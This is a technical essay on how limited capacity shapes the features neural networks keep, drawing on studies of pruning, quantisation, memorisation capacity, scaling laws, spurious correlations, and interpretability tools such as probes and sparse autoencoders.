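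*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) also tested the effect of removing weights, this time comparing errors across groups of people. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent, but the rate of false positives rose by 49.5 per cent for men and 6.3 per cent for women. Blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the training images, and blond women 14 per cent. The researchers conclude that compression preserves average performance by giving up performance on rare attributes.

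Those false positives, however, are non-blond men, who are not rare. The false positive rate also started very low, rising from 0.93 to 1.39 per cent. The false negatives in the same study show what happened to blond people.

| | Recognised by full networks | Recognised after pruning | Loss in points | Share of the original lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 37.4% | 32.1% | 5.3 | 14% |
| Blond women | 80.9% | 73.2% | 7.7 | 10% |

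So the rare group lost more in proportion but less in percentage points. The full networks already missed most blond men, so pruning can't have caused those errors. Age made a clearer difference than sex. The overall error rate rose by 49 per cent for older men and 8 per cent for young men.

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) found that most of the damage from pruning text classifiers was similarly concentrated in one subset of examples, however common their class was. Class frequency may therefore be a poor guide to what pruning removes, because a common class can contain unusual examples.

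### What compressed language models lose

Language models can be asked about single facts, so researchers can test more directly whether rare knowledge is lost first. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) quantised activations to four bits in four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each. They asked the models 2,000 general-knowledge questions without giving them any text to consult.

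Engineers usually judge such a model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 per cent, while accuracy on the questions fell by 10 to 23 per cent. Each model missed 139 to 164 questions that it had answered correctly before, and correctly answered only 44 to 58 that it had missed.

To estimate how widely known a fact was, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three models could answer the question before quantisation. The quantised models lost 43 to 51 per cent of the answers that none of the others could give. Of the answers that all the others could give, three models lost 6 to 9 per cent, and the fourth, which could answer the fewest questions to begin with, lost 19 per cent. Even after the researchers adjusted for the model's own confidence, which helps account for lucky guesses that any disturbance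 would upset, the odds of losing an answer fell by more than half with each additional model that could give it.

Much of this damage can fail to show up in the average loss, the quantity by which the argument ranks features. In one of the models, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the error from a rougher quantiser with random noise of the same total strength. Perplexity hardly differed (8.94 with the noise, 8.84 with the quantiser), but the model lost 506 of its 777 correct answers with the noise and 227 with the quantiser.

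The number of models that know a fact is only an indirect measure of how often the fact appears in training text. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or deleting neurons, and three were standard methods of pruning and quantisation. They asked for the capitals of 78 countries and counted how often each country and its capital occur together in Dolma, a large open collection of training text.

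Among the capitals that the intact model knew, more frequent pairs survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. For science questions, the correlation with the answer's frequency was 0.38. When the answer was a code given in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall it, the correlation was only 0.08. Frequency therefore matters for knowledge stored in the weights, but with a correlation of about 0.4, many rare facts survive and many common ones don't.

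Wang and Bagci also compared 16 kinds of task and found that one formula described most of the damage:

share of ability kept ≈ e^(−n·h).

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task. If one task keeps 80 per cent of its ability, a task twice as fragile keeps 64 per cent and one five times as fragile keeps 33 per cent. The tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage to the same model (median correlation 0.875).

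The best predictor of fragility was the margin, or how much more probable the right answer was than the best wrong one in the intact model. Fragility fell roughly with the square of the margin. We would expect this if damage adds noise to everything the network computes, and an answer changes when the noise exceeds its margin. On this reading, compression adds noise to all features rather than selecting them by utility, and the weakly held ones are lost first. This explains differences in fragility between tasks better than between single facts. The margin on a fact barely predicted whether it survived compression (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13), and facts with rare answers were still more easily lost when Wang and Bagci held the margin constant.

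The common order does not always hold. Under GPTQ, a quantisation method, different models lost their abilities in quite different orders, and tasks with long answers, such as writing code, had no consistent place in the order.

### A contrary result on rare facts

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, concluded that compression reduces accuracy on well-known facts proportionally more than on obscure ones. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. For each popularity group, they divided accuracy after compression by accuracy before. When pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small block, the least popular group kept 23 to 40 percentage points more of its original accuracy than the models did overall. The popular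 group still had the highest accuracy after compression.

Wang and Bagci trace the disagreement to what each study counted. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by how popular the entity in the question was, not by how frequent the answer was. In the test with capitals, frequently mentioned capitals survived better than rarely mentioned ones when their countries were mentioned equally often. When the capital's frequency was held fixed, the country's frequency made no consistent difference.

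Wang and Bagci also object that the comparison wasn't restricted to facts the model had stored before compression. Suppose that guessing a common answer gets 5 per cent of the questions in every group right, and that compression destroys half of the stored facts in each group. Accuracy on popular entities then falls from, say, 45 to 25 per cent, which is 56 per cent of the original. Accuracy on obscure ones falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent, which is 75 per cent of the original. The obscure facts seem better preserved, although the model has lost the same share of facts in both groups.

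Wu and colleagues have a second measure that counts only answers the model got right before compression, and it shows the same pattern on PopQA. They describe it as a share of previously correct answers, but the formula divides by all the questions in the group. That division alone would give a lower figure for a group with few correct answers to lose. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. On balance, the evidence favours the view that facts with rare answers are lost first.

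The measured loss also depends on the form of the test. Suppose that accuracy falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If the model has to write the answer, it has lost a quarter of its ability. If it chooses from four options, guessing would give 25 per cent, so it has lost 43 per cent of its ability above chance. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of what damage affects first, and nine of them shrank, vanished or reversed after correcting for chance or comparing tasks in the same format. They mention UniComp, a 2026 comparison that includes distilled models and finds that knowledge holds up better than reasoning. Neither their own experiments nor those of Wu and colleagues cover distillation.

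A model can also lose only part of its information about something. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantised small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. The paper suggests that this happens because the quantisation format keeps more precision in the input and output layers than in the layers between them.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Two groups have measured how much language models can store, using artificial data whose information content they could calculate. One found about 2 bits per parameter, and the other found about 3.6.

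The lower figure comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). The researchers invented people with random names and attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and a university chosen from 300 carries about 8. Each person's attributes total about 48 bits, and the name adds about 7 if there are a million people. The researchers then used each model's predictions to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored.

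Models of many sizes and shapes stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, storing 55 bits about each of a million people would take about 28 million parameters. When each fact had appeared only 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter, so a model that lacks a rare fact may still have unused capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with useless text, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. When each biography appeared 100 times in training, the models stored a twentieth as much knowledge from the biographies as they had without the useless text. Adding a special token to the start of every biography raised this to half. This change to the data let models of the same size store ten times as much useful knowledge, presumably because they used less of their capacity for the useless text.

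The higher figure comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which used strings of random tokens. These strings have no pattern to learn, so any information the model stores about them must have been memorised.

1. Calculate the information in a string. For example, 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contain 64 × 11 = 704 bits.
2. After training, calculate how many bits it would take to specify the string to someone who has the model. This is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the string. If the result is 200 bits, the model has stored 504.
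3. Add up the stored bits over all strings, and train new models on more and more strings until the total stops rising.

The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, from 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, models with 16-bit weights ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so the models used little of the extra precision.

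The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the higher one as a refinement of the lower. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most that a model can memorise from any dataset, so a lower figure for one kind of data doesn't contradict theirs. Facts may also take more room than random strings. The biographies of each person varied in wording, and the model had to connect each attribute to a name in a way that let it answer questions later. To continue a random string, a model needs only the order of the tokens. The training also differed, and nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap.

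These figures make it very plausible that models have too little room to memorise their training text. At the higher rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.002 bits per token. Whether models have enough room for facts depends on which facts are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

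An image classifier seems to have much more spare capacity. The labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs contain at most 10 bits each, or about 13 million bits in total. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, which at 3.6 bits each would hold about 92 million bits, seven times as much. But the 3.6-bit figure comes from language models, and nobody has shown that it applies to image classifiers. The capacity to store labels is also a poor guide to how many weights a network needs to detect a slit pupil from pixels.

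Limited capacity can also be useful. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. A shortage of capacity therefore removes details of single examples as well as features, and it may even help the model learn some features.

### Two explanations of why larger models do better

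The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow. Researchers commonly describe it as

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to measurements. Huang and colleagues point out that the term A/N^α remains however much data there is, so larger models can remove some loss that smaller ones never will. The formula doesn't specify whether the smaller models lack whole skills or do everything a little worse.

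According to the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, smaller models completely lack the less frequently used skills. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(1+α), a model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on all the later ones, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. With the exponent of 1.4 from their toy experiment, α is 0.4, so doubling the parameters removes 24 per cent of the avoidable loss. The curve is smooth because each additional skill changes the average loss so little.

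Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that models already represent all features and that extra width reduces the interference between them. In a layer of width m, the squared overlaps of a feature direction of length 1 with m perpendicular reference directions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared error from interference is therefore proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. If depth grows in proportion to width, doubling the width takes about eight times as many parameters.

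| | Missing skills | Overlapping features |
|---|---|---|
| What a small model lacks | Rare skills, completely | Precision in all features |
| How one skill improves with size | Abruptly, at a particular size | Gradually |
| What sets the rate of improvement | How fast skill frequencies fall off | Mostly the geometry of the layer |

Liu, Liu and Gore encouraged or discouraged overlap between features in toy networks. With little overlap, the networks dropped features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With a lot of overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. Guo and colleagues found the same 1/m decline in their toy networks, but only above the width at which every feature has a direction.

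The evidence from language models is mixed. Liu, Liu and Gore examined several families of open models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen. The output layer of each model has one direction for each token in its vocabulary. All tokens had directions of appreciable length, and the squared overlaps between directions fell approximately as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After subtracting a constant, the loss fell as about 1/m^0.9, close to the predicted 1/m.

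This supports the overlap account for tokens, but a token is a much coarser unit than most features. A model may have a direction for the word "pupil" and still be unable to draw inferences from slit pupils. Larger models also have more layers and more neurons for computing features, so less overlap may not be the only cause of the decline in loss.

Michaud and colleagues looked for separate skills in the Pythia models and found that the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a particular model size, as their account predicts. Most tokens improved more gradually, which fits the overlap account as well. They also grouped tokens by how training on each would change the weights, and some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. This is weak evidence for separate units, because a clustering method will divide the data into groups even when there are no sharp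 boundaries.

An abrupt rise in a test score isn't decisive either. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 11 to 60 per cent.

In the OLMo experiments, only the larger models learned the rarest invented tasks. This result fits the account of missing skills better, although interference during training may have caused the smaller models' failures. Both accounts could be true of the same model. A wide layer may have a direction for every common feature while the network lacks the neurons to compute many rare ones. In that case, a larger model would read the existing features more precisely and also add new ones.

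### When larger networks do worse on minority groups

Larger networks do not always use better features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied networks more than large enough to fit every training example. They used the celebrity photographs, in which sex is a misleading clue to hair colour, and photographs of birds, in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. They gave examples from minority groups more weight in training to counteract the imbalance in group sizes. As the networks grew, average test error fell, but error on the minority groups could rise.

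Their explanation is that a large network can memorise the exceptions to a misleading feature, so it can fit the training data while still using that feature. Suppose the background fits the bird in 900 of 1,000 training photographs and doesn't in the other 100. The bird's shape, which is hard to make out, indicates the right label in 80 per cent of each group.

| | Using shape | Using background |
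|---|---|---|
| Photographs misclassified | 200 | 100 |
| Error if both groups have equal weight | 20% | 50% |

A small network cannot memorise many photographs, so with equal weights for the two groups it does best by using the bird's shape. A large network can reach zero training error with either feature by memorising the photographs that the feature gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues show in a linear model that training then favours the solution that requires less memorising, which here means using the background. The memorised exceptions don't help with new photographs, so the network misclassifies every bird in front of an unusual background.

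Giving the minority extra weight doesn't help the large network, because the number of exceptions stays the same, but discarding most of the majority does help. With 100 photographs left in each group, the network would have to memorise 40 if it used shape and 100 if it used the background. Sagawa and colleagues found that reducing the majority in this way gave large networks low error on the minority, even though they were trained on less data.

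The harm therefore depends on the data as well as on the network's size. If shape indicated the right label in 95 per cent of the photographs, it would have only 50 exceptions, and the large network would use shape without any help. The harm also depends on the extra weights. Without them, a small network would use the background too, because the background misclassifies 10 per cent of all photographs and shape misclassifies 20 per cent. Enlarging the network would then not make it switch to a worse feature.

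Later results are consistent with this. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language networks of different sizes without group weights. Larger networks did no worse on the worst-off group and sometimes did better. Networks pretrained on other data improved consistently with size on the bird photographs. Pretraining may help by making the real feature easier to detect, which leaves fewer exceptions to memorise.

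In the pruning experiments on celebrity photographs, smaller networks did worse on blond men, whereas in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, larger networks did worse on minority groups. These results do not conflict, because the pruning experiments also used ordinary training without group weights.

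## What missing features mean for interpreting a trained network

People who try to explain a network by its internal workings usually look for concepts they already have, such as fur or irony. If training left out some features and merged others, the network will lack some of these concepts and may represent others in a form that the investigator's method misses. Chris Olah, who later co-wrote the toy-model study with Elhage, has suggested that some networks are hard to read because they lack capacity.

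### Confused concepts in mid-strength models

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described Olah's conjecture about how interpretability changes as models get stronger. On this view, very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the full concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only approximate them. Still stronger models can express the full concepts and become easier to interpret again. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected interpretability to fall again somewhere around human-level performance, as the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

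The linear bottleneck shows how limited capacity could blend concepts together. If a network keeps only the sum of fur and long snouts, an investigator finds a direction that has no good name. With enough capacity, the network would keep both features separate, and the investigator could name each one.

But a neuron can also be hard to interpret when no concept is missing, if a single neuron is the wrong unit to examine. In superposition, a neuron may respond to several unrelated features that later layers can still extract individually. Even without superposition, a linear bottleneck can spread each feature across all its neurons without losing information.

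Olah commented on Hubinger's post that it was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. When asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, he guessed that it has abstractions no human player has, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this view, the final fall in the curve means that useful concepts take people more and more work to learn.

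He was more cautious in a later comment on the LessWrong post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* He had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017, as a vague intuition, and thought people shouldn't take it too seriously. He based it on his impressions of a few image networks. In his experience, a network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. Large convolutional networks for small pictures are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He said these observations were neither rigorous nor systematic.

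Olah also listed other explanations that, unlike the original one, don't require the network to lack the concept. Networks trained on easy datasets may overfit more, and overfitting may make features harder to interpret. The later networks may have less superposition. Overfitting and superposition may also combine, because a feature that detects one very specific case is rare, and rare features are the easiest to pack together. The pattern may also be specific to vision, or only to the models he had studied. He suspected several causes together, and for language models he thought superposition was the main one.

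Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists for language models. In an exchange reproduced in the LessWrong post, he pointed out that one-layer transformers, the smallest language models of the usual type, are easier to interpret than large ones, while tiny image models are very hard to interpret. This is a serious problem for the capacity explanation, because text has far more useful features than a one-layer model could hold, so such a model should be among the hardest to interpret.

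The post's author replied that one-layer models might belong at the simple end of the curve, and that every larger language model so far might still be in the valley. This may be true, but it makes the conjecture almost untestable. Without a measure of model strength that fixes where the valley begins, anyone can place a readable small model to the left of it and an unreadable large model inside it. Another reader proposed measuring the amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the share, because people may understand nearly everything a tiny language model does even though it does very little.

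Later evidence has given the conjecture little support. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed to a study of image networks, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, thought the evidence for crisp concepts was weak. Stronger image classifiers seem to have concepts close to human ones, but it is hard to be confident what those concepts are without knowing how the network computes them. He added that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover, just as neuroscientists can't identify ordinary human concepts from a brain's wiring.

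Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one coordinate of BERT, a language model. They found one in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for random directions in the same layer and 14 per cent for random sets of sentences. A unit that looks meaningful may therefore be no more meaningful to the network than a direction chosen at random.

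### Decodable, represented and used

"The network has this concept" can mean three things. A feature is decodable if an investigator can train a decoder to recover it from a layer's activations. It is represented if the layer has a direction or other structure for that feature itself, not just for something correlated with it. It is used if changing only that feature inside the network changes the output. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from the presence of information in a layer to a full account of what the network does with it, and stress that evidence for one level is not evidence for the next.

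The usual decoder is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that the investigator trains on the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't represent the feature. The film-rating network described earlier detects only praise for the acting, which has a correlation of 0.6 with praise for the plot. A probe for praise for the plot would explain 36 per cent of its variance, but only because of that correlation. On films for which the two are uncorrelated, even a probe trained on those films would explain none of it. Hermann and Lampinen could also decode colour and shape from untrained networks with random weights, so a probe's score means little without an untrained network's score for comparison.

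A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the network does represent. For example, when a network represents two sparse features in one dimension, only a decoder with a ReLU recovers them well. A poor linear score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

An investigator has to intervene on a feature to find out whether a network uses it, as Huang and colleagues did with the stored order of tokens in their language models. A feature's strength in the activations is a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split a model's activation pattern for a concept into two parts. One part, a few directions chosen for their influence on the model's output, held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When this part was replaced with its counterpart from a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers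 in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest was replaced. Nobody seems to have replicated this result, which comes from a company's own models, but it suggests that searching for the largest variation could miss what most affects the output.

### Features that the last layer hardly uses

A network can represent a feature well but give it little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 photographs in the standard training set show a bird against the wrong background. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset that varied how often bird and background matched. They then tested each network on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against plain grey,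 and recorded its accuracy on the group of photographs it classified worst.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary photographs | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The right-hand column shows that the network in the last row recognises the birds about as well as the other networks do, as long as no misleading background outweighs them. A reader who saw only the middle column would think that this network had hardly learned to recognise the birds.

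The remedy follows from this.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep everything before it.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of photographs in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on the standard dataset, and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The earlier layers must therefore already have captured most of the information needed for the task. Some of the pruned networks that missed blond men may likewise have had adequate features for hair but weighted them badly, though nobody tested this by retraining their last layers.

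Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy, with the groups in their training proportions, from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on the birds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent on the celebrities. Relying on the background therefore gave better results on the training mixture. This fits the argument's claim that the output is the best guess the captured features allow, and it means that bad errors on a minority of inputs don't show that a feature is missing.

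The bird features may have survived from earlier training, because Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. They therefore also trained a smaller network on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second, harder image that determined the label.

When the digit in the top half always matched the label in training, the network's accuracy fell to zero on pictures whose halves disagreed. But a linear probe on the last convolutional layer could decode the bottom half with high accuracy if it showed one of two other digits or one of two kinds of clothing. The probe did much worse when the bottom half showed a car or a truck. When the digit disagreed with the label in as few as 1 per cent of training pictures, the probe could decode even the vehicles almost as well as a network trained only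 on vehicles could classify them.

Shah and colleagues were right about which features the outputs depend on, but the networks may often represent features they don't use. A feature seems most likely to be absent when it is much harder to learn than another feature that always predicts the label in training. This also fits gradient starvation, since once the network predicts every label correctly from the digit, no errors remain from which to learn the vehicle.

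The benefit of retraining only the last layer varies. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified pictures with conflicting texture and shape by their shape 21.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 34.0 per cent when its last layer was retrained on images whose texture had been replaced, and a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4 per cent, so most of the difference came from the earlier layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical and other data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the group the network classifies worst but remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

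A probe tests whether a feature can be recovered from a network's activations given suitable training data, while the network's last layer determines how those activations affect the output. If a probe recovers a feature that the output doesn't depend on, retraining the last layer may be enough to make the network use it. If the probe can't recover the feature, the earlier layers probably have to change.

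### The dictionary has limited room too

To train a probe, an investigator must name a concept in advance and find examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding features without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns each activation of the trained network into a long list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying a fixed direction for each active latent by that latent's value and adding the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. The investigator then tries to name each latent from the inputs that activate it.

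The full set of directions is the dictionary, and its size is fixed before training, so a sparse autoencoder has limited capacity, like a narrow classifier. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyze a simple version of this problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and feature i is on in a fraction pᵢ of inputs. When it is on, it adds 1 to the loss if no latent represents it, and only λ, the penalty for one active latent, if a latent does. Giving the feature a latent lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). With N latents, the best dictionary therefore contains the N most frequent features, which is the same ranking by utility as in the classifier.

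In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of three sizes, the largest with about 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the rarer a concept was in the data, the larger a dictionary had to be to have a feature for it. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, a dictionary needs ten times as many latents to reach concepts ten times rarer.

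The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The information about the rest must be somewhere in the model. The missing boroughs may not each have a direction of their own in the middle layer, because the model might store some of them in other layers or as combinations of more general features. But a concept's absence from the dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks it.

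### Merged and silent latents

A dictionary that is too small also distorts the features it does contain. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on activations made from two features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the more frequent one exactly. They then made the second feature appear only when the first did, and in a fifth of those cases, as "poodle" might appear only with "dog". The latent still pointed mostly along the first feature, but with about a quarter as much of the second mixed in.

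Suppose "dog" is present in 25 per cent of inputs and "poodle" in 5 per cent, and an autoencoder has only one latent for both. A latent for "dog" alone misses the poodle part in 5 per cent of inputs, so its average squared error is 0.050 (ignoring the constant that the autoencoder can also add). The best single direction is the first principal component, which contains 0.236 parts of "poodle" for each part of "dog" and has an error of 0.038. This blend describes neither concept properly, but it lowers the average error by almost a quarter. A stronger penalty on active latents doesn't prevent the blending, because the blended latent is active on exactly the same inputs as one for "dog" alone. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the missing one.

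Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and they devised a way to measure it in real language models. They added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both it and an identical copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones captured, their directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. This happened in autoencoders of every size they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. The effect was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, adding a latent for style sheets in web pages removed that latent's direction mainly from an old latent for "rel", a piece of code that web pages use to link to style sheets.

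They did not test larger dictionaries or larger models, so it is unknown how much hedging remains at 34 million latents. Shi and colleagues point out that a merged latent may also describe the network correctly, because the network itself may merge correlated features, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. If a larger dictionary separates the two features, and changing each one has its own effect on the output, the network probably represents them separately.

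A larger dictionary brings a different error, in which a specific latent stops a general one from activating. In one dictionary for Gemma 2, a latent responded to words beginning with "s" but not to "short", which had its own latent. The penalty encourages this because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are. Removing the latent for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. The dictionary therefore contained the spelling information for "short", but an investigator who looked only at the latent for "s" would have concluded that it was missing. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors with nested dictionaries, whose small inner levels must also work without the outer ones. This improved results on most of their measures, but they doubt that any single setting can remove both errors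 for every feature.

### When common features take up the added room

Enlarging the dictionary may also capture fewer rare concepts than the simple ranking predicts. Some features, known as manifolds, are curved or span several dimensions. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle in two dimensions. An autoencoder can cover a circle with four latents, but using 24 can cover it more finely and lower the loss slightly further. The next latent may therefore lower the loss more by refining a common circle than by capturing a rare feature for the first time.

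In the model of Michaud and colleagues, two exponents determine how the number of features found grows with the total number of latents, N. The frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on one manifold falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is larger than α, adding latents to the same manifold soon reduces the loss less than using them for new features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features.

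A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents, causing the dictionary to miss other features. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features because about 97 per cent of its latents were used on that manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, but their results give good reason to doubt it. The slow improvement appeared when every point on a manifold had the same strength. When the strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They also found few latents with nearly identical directions in dictionaries for Gemma 2, though a finely covered manifold should produce many.

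More recent results are less reassuring. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 3.1, another language model, five types of dictionary kept improving on real manifolds even when their latents far outnumbered the manifolds' dimensions. In an earlier case, an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for one direction that had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. These findings show that some latents are wasted, but they don't show that common features take up most of a large dictionary.

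Even a very large dictionary doesn't seem to capture everything. Engels and colleagues, whose results appear in the same survey, fitted a curve to the share of activation variance that dictionaries for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model leave unexplained. The curve falls from about 31 per cent at 16,000 latents to about 22 per cent at a million, and levels off near 19 per cent. The 19 per cent figure is an extrapolation, and nobody knows how much of the unexplained variance comes from rare features and how much from structure that doesn't fit into a sparse list of directions.

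### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an investigator searches a cat and dog classifier's dictionary for a slit-pupil latent and finds none. How strongly this suggests that the network lacks the feature depends on how likely the search was to find it if it were there. Suppose the investigator initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the network had the feature. If the dictionary captures 60 per cent of the network's features, as with the boroughs, the failed search lowers that probability to 29 per cent. If it captures only a tenth of features as rare as this one, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. A failed search is therefore very weak evidence that a network lacks a rare feature.

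Other results support other conclusions, and each needs a further check.

| Result | Possible conclusion | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has no latent for the pupil | The pupil is too rare for this dictionary, or its latent is merged, silent or split into many | Train a probe on labelled photographs, then try a larger dictionary |
| A linear probe fails | This layer has no linear reading of the pupil | Try other layers, more examples and a small nonlinear decoder |
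| A probe succeeds | The layer represents the pupil or a proxy for it | Test where the pupil appears without its usual companions, and compare with an untrained network |
| A probe succeeds, but changing the feature inside the network has no effect | The network holds the pupil without using it | Retrain the last layer on photographs in which the easier features mislead |
| Every decoder fails | The network may lack the pupil | Edit only the pupil in photographs and see whether the output changes |

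The check in the last row is the most useful because it doesn't depend on how the network stores the feature. If replacing a slit pupil with a round one reliably moves the output from "cat" towards "dog", the network detects something about the pupil, even if neither the dictionary nor the probes revealed it. What it detects may not be the human concept. It could be the ratio of dark to bright pixels in the eye, for example, and to test this the investigator would have to find photographs in which the ratio is typical of a slit pupil but the pupil is round, or the reverse. Such substitutes are sometimes worth learning. Olah remarked below Hubinger's post that image networks had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

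If the output doesn't change, the network makes no use of the pupil in those photographs, but it may still represent it. Whether a decoder finds that representation depends partly on how powerful the decoder is. A very powerful one could compute the pupil's shape from surviving traces of the pixels, which wouldn't show that the network had computed it. A linear probe might miss a feature that the next layers read easily. The most informative decoder is therefore about as powerful as the part of the network after the layer being tested. If such a decoder has plenty of examples and still fails at every layer, that is good evidence that the network has no usable representation of the slit pupil. It doesn't establish that limited capacity is the cause, because interference or an easier feature during training could have produced the same network. Telling these causes apart requires retraining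 the network under changed conditions.
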